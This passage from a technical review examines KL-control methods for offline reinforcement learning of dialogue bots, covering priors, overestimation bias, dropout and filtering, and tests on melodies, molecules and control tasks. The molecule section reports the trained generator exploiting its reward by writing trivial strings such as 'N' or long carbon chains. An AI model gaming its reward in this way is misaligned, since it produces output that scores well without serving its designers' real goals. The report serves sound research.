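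Rawlik and colleagues show that plain probabilistic inference leads to this kind of solution, which control theorists call risk-sensitive because it depends on the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Given enough training examples, the learning rules in *Sequence Tutor* avoid this dependence on spread. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets, so the different answers to a joke would count as their average, 0.4.

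### Which policy serves as the prior

The name Ψ-learning comes from Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, an earlier and longer version of their 2012 paper. Their prior changes throughout learning, because each updated policy becomes the prior for the next update.

If the policy becomes its own prior after each round, the penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original prior. In the three-word example, a frozen prior at c = 2 gives "haha" a probability of 0.20, however long training lasts. When the prior is updated, the same factors apply again in each round. After four rounds at c = 2, "haha" has a probability of 0.66, the same as with a frozen prior at c = 0.5, and after ten rounds it has 0.98. Rawlik and colleagues prove that their policies converge to the lowest expected cost, and Ψ falls toward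 minus infinity for every action that isn't optimal.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) introduced G-learning to stop Q-learning from committing too early to actions that only looked good because of noise. Its experiments use a uniform prior over actions. The KL penalty has weight 1/β, and β grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the penalty fades and G-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning in the limit.

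Fox and colleagues also allow more informative priors. A prior could make it unlikely, but not impossible, that an agent walks into a wall, whereas Q-learning can only keep or remove the action. They recommend a prior that contains everything known about the task "but nothing more", since a wrong prior can slow learning. Their proof of convergence for a fixed β requires the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly, which a fixed set of saved conversations does not allow.

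Jaques and colleagues replaced the changing and uniform priors of earlier methods with their frozen pretrained network and kept c constant. In those earlier methods, the penalty helped the learner reach the policy with the highest reward. With a frozen prior and a constant c, the penalty also affects the final policy.

### Tests on melodies

Jaques and colleagues tested the three rules on melodies, with a reward based on a composition textbook. Unlike the later chatbots, the learner could explore during training. It generated its own sequences, occasionally with a random note, and a program scored them immediately. The experiments therefore tested the objective but not its use on fixed data.

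The prior was a recurrent network with one layer of 100 units, trained on melodies from 30,000 songs. At each step it chose among 38 actions. It predicted the next action correctly 92% of the time on held-out data, but its own melodies were dull, with frequent rests and long runs of the same note. The reward favoured staying in key, starting on the key note, repeating short motifs and following a large leap with a suitable resolution, and it penalised excessive repetition. The researchers set both c and γ to 0.5 and generated 100,000 melodies from each model for evaluation.

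| Measure | Prior | Ψ-learning | Log-prior Q-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in over-repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.02% | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the key note | 0.9% | 28.7% | 28.8% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 37.1% |
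| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 73.8% | 75.7% | 69.3% |

Repeated notes almost disappeared because the penalty was so large. Each excessive repetition incurred a penalty of 100 points, or 200 nats at c = 0.5. A prior that preferred repeating a note by 99 to 1 would offset only 4.6 nats of that. A unique highest note earned just 3 points at the end of the melody, and fewer melodies had one after training with any of the three rules. Jaques and colleagues attribute the decline to the small reward. Discounting probably contributed, since 3 points at the end amount to only 0.006 nats for a note chosen ten steps earlier.

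Ψ-learning and log-prior Q-learning performed almost equally well, so these measurements show no clear benefit from the entropy term or the soft backup. G-learning did much worse on several rules, although in theory it has the same optimal policy as Ψ-learning. Jaques and colleagues suggest that it earned less reward because it stayed closer to the prior, and its melodies had the highest average log p of the three. But this can't fully explain the out-of-key notes, because the prior played only 0.1% of notes out of key. Errors in what the network learned are a more likely cause, and the unsuitable starting weights may have added to them.

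The researchers also trained a model on the reward alone, from the same starting weights. The average log p of its notes fell to −3.65, about what it would be if the prior assigned all 38 actions equal probability. All three KL-control variants stayed above this level through 3 million training steps. A larger c raised the average further, but the researchers preferred the sound of the melodies at c = 0.5.

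Listeners recruited online then compared pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings. They rated the melodies from all three rules significantly higher than the prior's. They also rated those from log-prior Q-learning and Ψ-learning higher than those from G-learning, with no significant difference between the first two. The ratings are good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the melodies, but they don't show whether the KL penalty did, because the listeners heard no melodies from the model trained on the reward alone. The evidence for the penalty is the higher log p, which the penalty directly rewards.

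### Tests on molecules

The second application was the design of drug-like molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string in SMILES notation, where C stands for carbon and N for nitrogen. A network trained on such strings produced valid molecules only about 30% of the time. Jaques and colleagues used chemistry software to reward validity, ease of synthesis, drug-likeness and logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between water and an oily solvent. They chose Ψ-learning, with c = 2.85 and γ = 0.95.

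The model exploited the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N", or long chains such as "CCCCC", which score unrealistically well on logP. The researchers then penalised any string that was shorter than every training example or had more carbon atoms in a row than any of them. The reported results come from a model trained with these penalties.

| Measure | Prior | After Ψ-learning |
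|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Mean penalty for difficult synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Mean drug-likeness | 0.678 | 0.417 |

Valid molecules became somewhat more common and easier to synthesise, but drug-likeness fell by more than a third, even though it was part of the reward. The trained model tended to generate simple, carbon-rich molecules. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and that carbon is also very probable under the prior. They propose correcting this with a higher reward for drug-likeness.

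KL-control penalises monotony only lightly, so it offers little protection against this kind of shortcut. If the prior gives a character a probability of 0.5, a policy that always writes that character diverges from the prior by 0.69 nats per character. At c = 2.85, about 2 points of extra reward per character would offset this penalty. The researchers had to change the reward to rule out such strings.

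## How the prior limits inflated Q-values

Jaques and colleagues claim that Ψ-learning overestimates future reward less than Q-learning does because its soft backup avoids a hard maximum over noisy estimates. This explanation is incomplete, because a log-sum-exp without a prior is higher than the maximum. The prior brings the value down by weighting each token.

### A soft maximum without a prior

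The log-sum-exp of several numbers is never below the largest of them, because the sum includes the exponential of the largest number and every other term is positive. For estimates of 1 and 0, the maximum is 1 and the log-sum-exp is 1.31.

The difference is much larger with a full vocabulary. Suppose again that all 20,000 tokens are worth 0 and that the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The maximum is about 4.0 on average. Without a prior, the soft backup in units of reward is

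c · log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/c)

At c = 2, the value Jaques and colleagues used for dialogue, this comes to about 20.1. Of that, 2 · log 20,000 = 19.8 is the entropy bonus for choosing evenly among 20,000 tokens, which would remain even if every estimate were correct. The bonus has value under an objective that rewards variety, but it isn't reward from a user's reaction.

The errors themselves add only about 0.25 because the soft maximum sums over many tokens, whose errors partly cancel. But its total is a far worse estimate of future reward than the hard maximum.

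Other soft updates avoid this problem. One averages the Q-values with softmax weights, which can't give a result above the highest Q-value even without a prior. Song, Parr and Carin (2018) proved that an update of this type can reduce overestimation under certain conditions. Ψ-learning uses the log-sum-exp instead, so it needs the prior to keep the result from exceeding the highest Q-value.

### Weighting each token by the prior

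Let Q now stand for c times the G-function, which is the estimated future reward after subtracting the cost of later divergence. The KL-control backup is then

c · log Σ p(a′|s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′)/c)

Because the prior's probabilities add up to 1, the sum is a weighted average of the exponentials. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the backup can't exceed the highest Q-value. It also can't fall below the average Q-value under the prior. A Ψ-network performs the same calculation if its outputs contain the correct log prior, because exp(log p + Q/c) equals p · exp(Q/c).

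The effect of noise has a simple limit. If an error ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(ε/c) is exp(σ²/(2c²)). Errors of this kind therefore multiply the expected sum by exp(σ²/(2c²)). The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the expected backup exceeds its correct value by at most

c · σ²/(2c²) = σ²/(2c)

For σ = 1 and c = 2, the bias is at most 0.25, compared with about 4.0 for the maximum over 20,000 tokens. This limit holds whether or not the errors are correlated. If the tokens have equal value and the prior gives one of them a probability of 0.9, the bias is only about 0.05, because the backup depends mostly on a single estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high.

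A smaller bias at each step also adds up to a smaller total. Under the earlier formula, a bias of 0.25 per step produces a total bias of 0.25 at a discount factor of 0.5 and about 25 at 0.99. With the maximum, the totals are 4 and about 400.

The limit on the bias grows with the square of σ, so tripling σ raises it from 0.25 to 2.25. However, tokens with little data probably have the largest errors, and many of these tokens have very low prior probabilities. If σ is 5 for a large group of rare tokens with a combined prior probability of 0.01, and 1 for all the others, the bias of the weighted backup is at most 0.60, while the maximum is too high by about 20.

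### How far an unlikely token must be overrated

Suppose one token has an estimated Q-value of 4.0, all the other estimates are 0, and every token is truly worth 0. Ordinary Q-learning uses 4.0 as the value of the state, however implausible the token is. Under KL-control with c = 2, the value of the state depends on the token's prior probability.

| Prior probability | Backup when the token is overrated by 4.0 | Error needed to match the weight of all other tokens |
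|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 9.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 13.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 27.6 |

The last column is approximately c · ln(1/p). A token with a prior probability of one in a million must be overrated by nearly 28 units of reward before its term in the sum equals all the others combined, and even then the backup rises only to 1.4.

Above that point, almost every further unit of error passes into the backup. At an error of 40, the value of the state is about 12.4. The prior thus subtracts only a fixed amount, so it can't contain estimates that are already growing without limit, as they did for the simulated robots in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments. It helps mainly by stopping small errors in the Q-values of implausible tokens from starting such growth.

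Q-learning with a log-prior reward keeps the hard maximum but makes the same deduction. It compares tokens by Q − c · ln(1/p), so the one-in-a-million token again loses 27.6 units. Its backup is never higher than the Ψ-learning backup, because the maximum of a set of numbers never exceeds their log-sum-exp.

The soft backup helps when several tokens are about equally plausible. With ten tokens of probability 0.1 and errors of standard deviation 1, noise raises the hard maximum by about 1.5 on average and the soft backup by about 0.2. Avoiding a hard maximum therefore helps only with errors among plausible tokens, while the prior protects against implausible ones under both rules. People who talked to bots trained with each rule rated them similarly.

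### The case for soft updates when estimates are noisy

Fox and colleagues had already argued in 2015 that soft updates could remove the bias of Q-learning. Their β corresponds to 1/c. If c is close to zero, the update uses the highest estimate, which is too high on average. If c is very large, the update uses the average under the prior, which is too low unless every likely action is equally good. The result changes continuously between these extremes, so some value of c keeps the estimates unbiased if they start unbiased. The proof doesn't show how to calculate that value.

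In this argument, bias is the difference between the estimate and the best reward any policy could get. By that standard, a constant c causes underestimates even without noise. Suppose the best token has a prior probability of 0.1 and a value of 1, and every other token has a value of 0. The backup at c = 2 is then 0.13. This is correct under the KL-control objective, which penalizes the policy for choosing the best token more often than the prior does, but it is far below the reward of 1 that the bot could get.

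To avoid such underestimates, Fox and colleagues let the penalty fade as data accumulate and the estimates become more accurate. Fox (2019), in *Toward Provably Unbiased Temporal-Difference Value Estimation*, calculated the right amount of softness for a choice between two actions with normally distributed errors. In terms of c, the result is

c = (variance of the error in the difference) / (2 × true difference)

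If the true values differ by 1 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the difference between the estimates is 2 and c should be 1. Halving the standard deviation reduces c to 0.25. The formula applies to the softmax-weighted average, not the log-sum-exp. To use it, a learner has to estimate the true difference. Fox also notes that most published methods of this type keep the parameter constant, often at 1.

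A constant c is easier to defend in offline training, because the number of recorded steps is fixed. But some conversation states are recorded much more often than others. A common greeting may occur hundreds of times, while the middle of a long exchange may occur once. Fox and colleagues suggest that the parameter could vary with the state. Jaques and colleagues used c = 2 everywhere, so their penalty doesn't weaken in states with more data.

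### Experiments on noisy grids

Fox and colleagues measured the bias directly in experiments where an agent moved through an eight-by-eight grid toward a goal, with nine possible actions and random slips. In two of the three versions, the penalty for each step was also noisy. They calculated the correct values from the rules of the grid and compared each algorithm's estimates with these values over 250,000 updates, averaging over 100 runs.

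In both versions with noisy costs, G-learning reduced the bias and the absolute error faster than Q-learning, Double Q-learning, and Rawlik and colleagues' version of Ψ-learning. It also reached a good policy sooner. Even updates that always used the average under a uniform prior did better than Q-learning at first, but they later settled on the wrong values.

Fox and colleagues attribute the poor performance of the older Ψ-learning to the penalties it accumulates for actions that seem inferior. If noise causes one of these penalties early in training, the learner has to undo it later. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the chatbots, because Jaques and colleagues kept the prior frozen and their Ψ-values for inferior tokens don't fall indefinitely.

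The grid results are good evidence that a soft update can reduce bias from noise, but they don't test what happens when data is missing. At every step, the program picked a state and an action uniformly at random, so the learner saw the results of every action many times. A chatbot, by contrast, has 20,000 possible tokens and only one recorded choice in most states. The researchers also used five preliminary runs to choose how fast to reduce c for each version of the grid.

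### Tokens that never appear in the loss

The limit of σ²/(2c) assumes that the log prior in each Ψ-value is correct. Training doesn't ensure this, because each update gives only the recorded token a target that contains its log p. The other 19,999 tokens in that state have no target, but their Ψ-values still enter the log-sum-exp whenever an update uses that state as the next state.

The log-prior term therefore acts directly only on words that earlier bots wrote in a given state, while extrapolation error is more likely to affect the values of words they never wrote there. If an earlier bot wrote a word with a prior probability of 0.0001, each update on that word includes a term of −9.2. An equally improbable word that no bot wrote in that state gets no such correction.

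Two things keep the unrecorded word's value low. First, Jaques and colleagues initialised both the Q-network and the target network with the weights of a pretrained language model, so the initial output for a one-in-a-million word is about 13.8 nats lower than for a near-certain word. Second, the tokens share most of the network's weights, so training on improbable recorded words may also keep the values of similar unrecorded words low.

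Ψ-learning disturbs this starting point less than Batch Q does. Without reward, log p solves the Ψ-learning equation, so the network only needs to learn the changes due to reward. Batch Q's solution without reward is 0 for every token, so training erases the difference between likely and unlikely words even before the network has learned anything about reward. For example, training raises the output for a recorded word with a prior probability of 0.01 from −4.6 toward 0, while the output for a word with a probability of 0.9 starts at −0.1 and hardly changes.

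The initial weights aren't a perfect solution for Ψ-learning either. A language model's raw outputs may differ from log-probabilities by a constant in each state. The softmax cancels this constant, but the training target does not. Suppose all outputs are 10 too high. At a discount factor of 0.5, the target for a recorded token includes only 5 of that excess, so the first updates lower the token's output even if the reward is 0. Unless the network lowers the other tokens' outputs by the same amount, the recorded token loses probability to tokens without data.

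G-learning does not depend on what the network has retained, because the frozen prior weights every token in both the policy and the backup. If the network gave the same output for every token, a G-learning policy would equal the prior. A Ψ-learning policy would instead choose uniformly among 20,000 tokens, and its log-sum-exp would add 9.9 nats to the state's value. A G-network can still overestimate an unrecorded token's value, but the prior's deduction applies throughout training. Despite this advantage, G-learning did worse than Ψ-learning in the melody tests.

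### Plausible words and recorded words

The argument that the log-prior term reduces extrapolation error assumes that realistic tokens are also likely to be in the data. This may not hold, because the prior was trained on human text, whereas the saved replies came from more than 40 different models, some with extra training on sentiment or topic. Jaques and colleagues note that the language of these models varied significantly and that the models differ significantly from the policy being trained. The greater these differences, the less reliably a high prior probability indicates that a token is in the data.

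In the earlier example, the prior gives "okay" a probability of 0.6, "great" 0.3 and "haha" 0.1. Suppose the only record in this state is of a bot writing "haha". If the network overrates "great" by 4.0 and the other two values are correctly 0, the backup at c = 2 is 2.1. More than half of the error remains because "great" is a plausible word, even though it has no recorded outcome. This is common, since most states have only one recorded token. The prior narrows 20,000 candidates to a few sensible ones, but it doesn't distinguish those with evidence from those without.

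The mismatch can also keep good evidence from influencing the policy. If another model produced an unusual reply that users liked, the prior may give the words in that reply low probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.001 would need an advantage of almost 14 units of reward to become as likely as all the alternatives together.

Batch-constrained Q-learning takes its probabilities from a model of the recorded actions, which fits the problem of missing data more closely than a pretrained language model does. Jaques and colleagues preferred the pretrained model because it represents language better than a model trained on a small set of saved replies. That choice makes sense for producing readable sentences, but it weakens the connection to the data.

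In their experiments on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-link arm, they used the other approach, training the prior on the recorded steps. They ran 50 trials per method and condition. When the data came only from a fully trained expert, Batch Q failed to learn, which they attribute to poor coverage. On CartPole, Way Off-Policy consistently outperformed Batch Q and direct imitation of the data.

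These results support using a prior when data are missing, but they are limited evidence for using a language model as the prior. CartPole has only two actions, and the maximisation bias for two actions is about 0.6 in the earlier example. The full method also used dropout to lower its target values. The two parts of the penalty had different weights, 0.5 for the log prior and 0.1 for the entropy. The researchers report how well each method performed but not how accurate its Q-values were.

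### Divergence during training

The most direct evidence from the dialogue work comes from Jaques and colleagues, who tracked the policies' KL divergence from the prior throughout offline training. The divergence rose quickly and kept rising without the KL penalty, but remained lower throughout with KL-control.

All the bots started from pretrained weights, so the rising curve shows that initialisation alone didn't keep Batch Q close to ordinary language. The lower curve also addresses part of the concern about unrecorded tokens. If a policy gave half its probability to a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the prior, its divergence in that state would be at least 6 nats. A low divergence would therefore mean that few such tokens had become likely, whether or not they appeared in the loss. But the measurements come from offline training, and a live conversation can lead the bot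 into states unlike those in the data.

Low divergence is weaker evidence about overestimation because the penalty reduces divergence by design, and the policy depends only on the differences between Ψ-values in a state. If every value were 5 units too high, the policy and its divergence from the prior would not change, but bootstrapping could still carry the inflated values back to earlier states.

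Neither Jaques and colleagues' 2020 paper nor *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* compares estimated Q-values with the returns the bots obtained, so the reduction in overestimation is an inference from the form of the backup and the behaviour of the policies. In the final study, 80 people talked to the bots, and the researchers calculated rewards from the transcripts. They could therefore have tested for overestimation directly by comparing the network's initial estimate for each reply with the discounted reward that followed. For the KL-control bots, the comparison would also have to include the log-prior and entropy terms, since their estimates contain both. Running this test on Batch Q, Q-learning with a log-prior reward and Ψ-learning would show how much of any improvement came from the prior and how much from the soft backup.

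## Dropout lower bounds, action filtering and averaged priors

The KL penalty lowers the value of tokens that are unlikely under the prior, but a likely token can also have an inflated estimate. Way Off-Policy, the MIT group's full method, therefore also lowers the value of tokens whose estimates are unstable. The group compared the KL penalty with a filter that lets the Q-network choose only among tokens sampled from the prior, and also tried averaging several language models to get a better prior.

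### The lowest of five estimates

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The VHRED models had a dropout rate of 0.2. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Jaques and colleagues kept it on in the target network. For each update, they ran this network M = 5 times with different units switched off and kept the lowest estimate.

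Suppose the five estimates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for "thanks", and 0.2, 1.4, 1.9, 2.9 and 3.1 for "banana". "Thanks" ranks higher by the lowest estimate (0.9 to 0.2), even though "banana" has the higher mean (1.9 to 1.0). If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16σ below their mean, so taking the minimum reduces a token's value more when its estimates vary more.

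The group's formula takes the minimum across runs for each token separately. If 20,000 tokens were all worth 0 and each of five runs gave every token an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of these minimums would be about 1.2, compared with a highest value of about 4.0 in a single run. Finding the highest value in each run first and then taking the lowest of the five would still give about 3.7. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which adapted the method to Atari games, uses this second order, taking the minimum after the soft backup.

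The established alternative to dropout, Clipped Double Q-learning, trains two independent pairs of Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates. For the chatbots, a second pair would have added about 153 million parameters. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* also points out that networks that start from the same pretrained weights are hardly independent. Dropout produces several estimates from one network but requires extra computation.

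The preprint relies on Gal and Ghahramani (2016), who argued that the spread of a network's outputs under dropout approximates Bayesian uncertainty. It doesn't test whether the spread is wider for tokens without data, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. A token's estimate is a weighted sum of the network's last hidden units, and switching off a fifth of them changes the sum by an amount that depends on the weights and the units' activity. With ten times as many records and the same average outcome, the best-fitting weights would be about the same, and so would the spread.

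The five runs also share the network's learned errors. If the network wrongly assigns every compliment a value of 4.0, all five estimates will be close to 4.0 and taking the minimum will remove little of the error. Pretraining may make this worse. The language model learned from human text with dropout on, so its outputs for familiar words may be stable even in states where no bot ever wrote those words.

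Users rated Batch Q about the same with the dropout minimum as without it. The evidence for using separate networks is better. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) trained simulated robots on fixed data and found that a single Q-network sometimes failed where two succeeded. Using the lower of the two estimates usually worked slightly better than using a weighted mixture of the lower and the higher. Because these networks were trained separately, the result supports pessimistic estimates but not the use of dropout to get them.

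### Filtering tokens instead of penalising them

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a model of the recorded actions and samples several candidate actions from it. Another network, the perturbation model, adjusts each candidate within a fixed range, and BCQ chooses the one with the highest Q-value. The MIT group adapted this to text as Discrete Batch-Constrained Q-learning (DBCQ), which samples candidate tokens from the pretrained language model and outputs the one with the highest Q-value. DBCQ also uses the dropout minimum, but it has no perturbation model because a network can't adjust a word slightly as it can a motor command.

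A filter can produce nearly the same policy as a penalty. In the earlier example with three words, the rewards for "okay", "great" and "haha" are 0, 1 and 2. If the Q-values are correct and the filter draws N samples, the probabilities are:

| Word | Prior | Filter, N = 2 | KL-control, c = 2 | Filter, N = 10 | KL-control, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
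| great | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| haha | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

*Value Flows* (2025) describes this kind of sampling as an implicit KL constraint. A token can be chosen only if it is among the N samples drawn from the prior, so its probability is at most N times its prior probability. The divergence from the prior is therefore at most log N, or 2.3 nats for ten samples.

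A filter uses only the ranking of the Q-values, while KL-control also uses the size of their differences, so the two methods respond differently to errors. Suppose many tokens are equally plausible and their Q-values are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A filter with ten samples picks the token with the highest Q-value, and its policy diverges from the prior by about 1.4 nats per token. KL-control at c = 2 diverges by about 0.13. Neither method gains any reward, but over a 20-token reply the filter diverges by 28 nats and KL-control by 2.5.

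The filter is safer when a rare token is badly overrated. Suppose a token has a prior probability of one in a million and its value is overestimated by 40. KL-control at c = 2 chooses it almost every time, while the filter with ten samples chooses it at most once in 100,000 steps on average, however large the error.

In dialogue, DBCQ produced incoherent replies. Jaques and colleagues explain that its Q-values include no term for the prior, so training moves the Q-network away from ordinary language and makes its estimates for plausible tokens unrealistic. DBCQ then chooses among sensible candidates using values that have little meaning, much as in the example with pure noise.

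They caution that the missing perturbation model "may be critical" to BCQ's performance. Later work makes this less likely. *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) removed the perturbation model from the original robot version of BCQ, and the simplified method matched or exceeded BCQ on most of the tasks where any method made progress. Gu had also worked on the dialogue papers.

### Averaging several language models

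To reduce the mismatch between the prior and the many models that wrote the saved replies, the 2019 preprint tried a weighted average:

p_MA(a|s) = Σ S(M) · p(a|s; M)

The sum runs over the models M, and the weights S(M) add up to 1. A weight can reflect a model's quality or the share of the data it generated.

Suppose one model has a weight of 0.7 and gives "haha" a probability of 0.001, while another has a weight of 0.3 and gives it a probability of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.061. At c = 2, "haha" needs an advantage of about 13.8 units of reward to become as likely as all other words together if the first model alone is the prior, but only about 5.5 if the average is. If users liked the second model's joke, the new bot can now learn from their reaction.

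Weighting each model by its share of the data brings the prior closer to the policy that produced the records, but fixed weights can't reproduce that policy exactly. Once a reply has begun, the models that often start replies that way are more likely to have written it, so their weights should rise. An averaged prior also doesn't match the Q-network's initial parameters, which come from a single model, and it requires running every model in the average for each token.

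In the 2019 study, users gave the bot with the averaged prior almost the same total rating as the one with a single prior. The 2020 paper doesn't include the averaged-prior bot.

### Tests on CartPole and Acrobot

The control tasks in the 2020 paper compare the penalty and the filter without the complications of language. An ordinary Q-learning agent, the behaviour policy, practised each task for 20,000 steps, and the other methods learned from its records. The researchers tested four conditions:

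| Condition | Recorded data |
|---|---|
| Full buffer | All 20,000 steps, including the agent's early mistakes |
| Concurrent | A moving window of the latest 1,000 steps, seen in the same order as the agent saw them |
| Expert | The last 10,000 steps, by which time the agent had usually mastered the task |
| Noisy | Steps by an agent that acted at random 30% of the time |

The prior was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs data from that code. This one reconstructed the next state from the code for the current state and also predicted the recorded action. DBCQ and Way Off-Policy both used this prior, and a third method, imitation, sampled actions directly from it.

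Imitation did worst when the data contained mistakes, because it copied them, and Batch Q failed on expert data. DBCQ matched or beat both methods in every condition, but it did less well on noisy or imperfect data because its candidate actions came from the imitation model. Way Off-Policy did best in all four CartPole conditions and outperformed the behaviour policy. The paper presents the scores only as charts and discusses Acrobot much less specifically.

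The unequal weights on log p (0.5) and −log π (0.1) probably helped with noisy data. With these weights, the penalty wasn't a true KL divergence, and the best policy for a single choice without reward is proportional to the fifth power of the prior. In CartPole, an otherwise perfect agent that acts at random 30% of the time takes the wrong one of the two actions in 15% of steps, and a perfect imitation would do the same. DBCQ drew two samples, so even with correct Q-values it would choose the wrong action whenever both samples were wrong, in about 2% of steps. Raising the prior to the fifth power reduces the error rate to about 0.02%, even without a reward. With equal weights, as in the dialogue objective, the policy without reward would still be wrong in 15% of steps.

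CartPole and Acrobot are small tasks, and even Acrobot has only three actions. The CartPole test also used the Ψ-learning loss while the Acrobot test used the ordinary Q-learning loss, so the tests don't show that either loss works on both tasks.

### Later comparisons of penalties and filters

Wu and colleagues treated KL-control and BCQ as special cases of one framework and compared them on four simulated robots, using five million-step datasets per robot. A KL penalty in the Q-values, as in KL-control, always clearly outperformed BCQ, although BCQ improved on the partly trained policy that generated the data. Penalising the Q-values usually worked slightly better than penalising only the policy update. Replacing KL with other divergences made no consistent difference.

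*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports the opposite result for Atari games, where its version of BCQ "greatly outperforms" KL-control with Ψ-learning and the dropout minimum. This version's filter removes every action whose probability is too small a fraction of the most likely action's, instead of sampling. In the three-word example, a threshold of 0.3 excludes "haha", and the bot always says "great". The filter's probabilities come from a model of the recorded actions. KL-control had the same kind of prior, and the researchers had it pick the highest-valued action instead of sampling, since variety has no benefit in these games. They did little tuning.

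The quality of the model that proposes actions may explain part of this disagreement. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their filter performed much worse with a variational autoencoder, the usual choice in earlier robot studies, than with an autoregressive model, which generates an action one component at a time. With the autoregressive model, the filter scored 91 out of 100 on a simple maze, compared with 26 for BCQ and 56 for BEAR, a method that limits divergence from the data. On a task with a robotic hand and a pen, BCQ scored 44 and the filter scored 28. Sampling five actions was often enough for a large improvement. On some datasets, sampling many more made the results worse, probably because the samples then included more actions with overestimated values.

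Recent studies haven't settled the question. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a robotics company, trained a policy only to imitate the data and used a separate Q-network to rank its proposals. Across 30 simulated tasks, this method had an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 47.9% for a policy trained on the same type of value estimates. Policies trained on such estimates also drifted further from the data. In one test, 16.8% of actions from a policy with an imitation penalty fell outside the region that covers 95% of an imitator's actions, compared with 6.8% for imitation alone.

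*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) found that in nearly every task, training a policy to maximise Q-values while staying close to the data at first worked better than choosing among sampled actions. Choosing among sampled actions did better only after the robots had collected more data, which a purely offline learner can't do. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) filters sampled actions because this takes less compute with large models, but notes that training the policy directly may work better.

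In DBCQ, as in the design that Lin and colleagues recommend, a frozen model proposes actions and a Q-network ranks them. But their proposals came from a model of the recorded actions, while DBCQ's came from the pretrained prior. A filter trained on the saved replies would be a fairer test of their design, though there may be too few replies to train a good one.

Penalties are also harder to tune. According to *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025), results in many methods depend strongly on the penalty's weight, which researchers have to set during training. With a design like that of Lin and colleagues, they can change the number of samples after training. Wu and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by running the policies in the simulator, because the learned Q-values were a poor guide to performance. To do the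 same for a chatbot, its designers would need people to talk to every version. The MIT group reported no results for dialogue bots with values of c other than 2.

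## Turning human replies into rewards for tokens

Penalties, filters and pessimistic estimates all need a reward. The MIT group calculated its rewards from the transcripts after the conversations ended. Suppose a user types "I passed my exam!", a bot replies "that is great! what will you do now?", and the user answers "haha, sleep". A program has to turn this exchange into a number, and training then has to divide the credit among the ten tokens of the bot's reply.

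### The chat platform

The conversations took place on a website where people could chat with the group's dialogue models. The server could run more than 30 bots for hundreds of users at once, and it kept them all in memory because each took a long time to load. In *Neural Chat Web*, Ferguson, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to run a study on the site, in which participants either choose a bot from a list or talk to one anonymous bot that the program picks at random. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, receive a code at the end that links them to their conversation.

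Users can click an up or down arrow beside each reply. After at least three turns, or six in the 2020 study, they can close the chat and rate the bot as a whole. The 2020 interface also displays the sentiment a program detects in the user's messages. Sentiment later became part of the reward, so the display may have influenced the reactions the researchers wanted to measure.

By the time of the 2019 preprint, the more than 40 models on the site had produced 14,232 pairs of user input and bot response. The 2020 paper used 46,061 pairs, of which filtering removed 882, or about 2%. The group did not release the conversations because they contain names, ages and locations, so outside researchers cannot recompute the rewards or try new ones.

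### What the program measured

The sentiment score comes from DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict which emojis they contain. It gives a short text a probability for each of 64 common emojis. The researchers observed how well it detected users' emotions in chat and then gave each emoji a weight. The score is the sum of the probabilities multiplied by their weights. If a message gets a probability of 0.6 for a laughing face with a weight of 1 and 0.4 for a sad face with a weight of −0.5, its sentiment score is 0.4.

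The other signals are mostly counts and comparisons. The table lists their definitions and their weights in the total reward, with the 2019 weights rounded. In the formula for conversation length, N is the number of turns and n is the position of the reply.

| Signal | Calculation | Needs the user's reaction? | Weight, 2019 | Weight, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Emoji score of the user's answer | Yes | 0.142 | 0.10 |
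| Sentiment transition | Whether the most positive point came after the most negative | Yes | 0.142 | – |
| User laughter | Count of "ha" in the answer; in 2020 also strings such as "lol" | Yes | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the answer | Yes | 0.148 | – |
| Conversation length | γ^(N−n) · N | Yes | 0.120 | – |
| Sentence similarity | Closeness of the bot's reply to the user's message in a sentence-embedding model | No | 0.138 | 0.15 |
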